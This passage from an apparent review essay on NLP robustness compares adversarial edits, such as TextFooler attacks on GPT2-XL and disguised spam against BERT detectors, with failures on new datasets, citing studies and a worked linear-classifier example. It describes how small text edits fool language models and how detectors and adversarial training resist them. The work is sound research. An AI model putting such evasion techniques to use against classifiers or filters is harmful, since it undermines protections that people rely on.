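By the usual measure, TextFooler's adversarial edits succeeded against GPT2-XL on 94.9% of the MNLI examples it had classified correctly, but the figure was 6% by Gupta and colleagues' own measure. Their measure counts an edit only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and gets past a detector trained to recognise TextFooler's edits, so the 6% describes a model protected by that detector. For three of the five attacks they tried, around 40% of the edits to MNLI examples changed the correct answer,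 according to GPT-4. Even if TextFooler's share was that high, more than half of the examples would still have had a valid edit that fooled the model without the detector. Yet SNLI was one of the new datasets that they considered solved for models trained on MNLI.

Success on a new dataset doesn't guarantee success on edited text. Gupta and colleagues didn't calculate how closely results on the different tests were related, but the results differ by task. Sentiment classifiers did well on nearly everything, and the best reached 95.7% on IMDb reviews edited to reverse their verdict. In reading comprehension, no model kept an F1 score above 90 on new data, and the best model scored 79.3% on edited BoolQ questions. The two failures might have only the difficulty of the task in common.

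### Is general ability the common factor?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues defend a version of this explanation. Across nine models and six datasets, accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency across the 24 presentations. They conclude that models become robust once they master a task, and that researchers could spend less effort measuring robustness separately.

Some of this relationship is automatic, because a model that answers nearly everything correctly can't change its answers often. But not all of it is, as the film reviews in the first section showed. Accuracy also doesn't fully explain consistency. On BoolQ, GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-OSS-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

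The study covered harmless changes such as paraphrases, extra spaces and different worked examples, but it didn't include adversarial edits or compare familiar datasets with new ones. The accuracy line described earlier gives a similar result for new datasets, since models that do better on SQuAD generally do better on other text too. A model that is good at a task would then score well on both changed inputs and new datasets, even if the two failures had different causes. This would explain why raw scores often rise together, and why the relationship almost disappeared when Taori and colleagues subtracted general accuracy.

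No experiment of that kind seems to exist for current language models. Boglioni and colleagues controlled for ordinary accuracy in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but tested them only on new datasets. A proper test would measure both failures in many models, along with their scores on ordinary text, preferably using the same task.

### The worst edit and the average dataset

Another argument for separating the problems is that researchers optimise different quantities. Wang, Hu and colleagues write the two goals side by side. For edits, the goal is the min-max problem from adversarial training, in which the model minimises its loss on the worst allowed edit. For new datasets, a model f should minimise

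$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$$

where ℓ is the loss and e stands for one of many possible datasets. This formula contains only averages, so one odd review barely affects the result.

This difference is real, but it doesn't match the distinction between edits and datasets. Researchers can measure either failure in either way:

| | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
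| Small edits | Random typos | A search for the most damaging typo |
| New data | Accuracy on Amazon reviews | Accuracy on the worst group of examples |

The two kinds of robustness may therefore seem to disagree partly because one is measured by searching for failures and the other by averaging over examples. Taori and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because robustness to random corruptions also predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 poorly.

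### A cue can help with one failure and cause the other

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) challenges the idea of a shared cause more directly. It shows that, in a simple linear model, training against small changes can increase reliance on spurious features. This reliance can make the model harder to attack when the spurious correlation still holds in the test data.

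For example, suppose a reliable feature and a spurious one both equal 1 for a positive review, and a classifier answers "positive" when its weighted total is above zero. One classifier gives the reliable feature a weight of 1 and ignores the other, while a second gives each a weight of 0.5. An attacker can move the two features by a combined straight-line distance of 1.2. This lowers the total by at most 1.2 times the length of the weight vector, which is 1 for the first classifier and about 0.71 for the second.

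| Classifier | Original total | After the worst change | If the spurious cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable feature only | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Both features equally | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |

Using both features protects the classifier because an attacker has to change both to do the same damage. But it leaves the classifier unable to determine the label when a new dataset reverses the cue.

This doesn't contradict the film studio example, where an attacker could replace the name freely, because which result applies depends on the edits the attacker can make. Moayeri and colleagues also find that if the attacker faces a separate limit on each feature, training against attacks increases reliance on spurious features only when those features have a larger scale than the reliable ones. Their result refutes the claim that removing spurious cues always helps with both failures.

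Many errors don't come from spurious cues. A typo can break a word into fragments that carry too little information, and swapping two digits can change the question. A model can lose accuracy on a new dataset because the text is harder, the vocabulary is unfamiliar or the annotators followed different rules. None of these causes of one kind of failure has an obvious counterpart in the other. The evidence on cues such as word overlap shows that the two failures can share a cause, but not how often they do.

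*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) claims that the two failures have different mechanisms in image models. During fine-tuning, robustness to adversarial changes rose and then often fell, while accuracy on new kinds of pictures rose and levelled off. Separate causes could produce these different curves, but so could one cause that affects the two tests to different degrees.

### Each failure splits further

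Robustness to small edits isn't a single property either. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), researchers trained BERT to detect spam disguised with a few kinds of edit, such as inserted or invisible characters, then tested it on other kinds. Protection carried over well to similar edits but unevenly to different ones. On reordered text, the detector came within 4.0 points of one trained on the full range of attacks. It did much worse on homoglyphs, letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones.

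Gokhale and colleagues found a similar split. Training on random word edits raised RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI examples with synonyms from 77.0% to 80.2%, but lowered its accuracy on examples with swapped letters from 81.3% to 77.7%. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in six small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. Six types of edit left distinguishable patterns in the models' outputs and internal states, but the patterns only partly matched across models.

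The same is true of new datasets. Boglioni and colleagues found that doing unexpectedly well on one inference dataset did not reliably predict doing well on another. Splitting robustness into one property for edits and another for datasets would therefore still be too simple. A spam filter that withstands inserted characters may need separate training for homoglyphs, and an inference model that handles photo captions may need separate testing on science questions.
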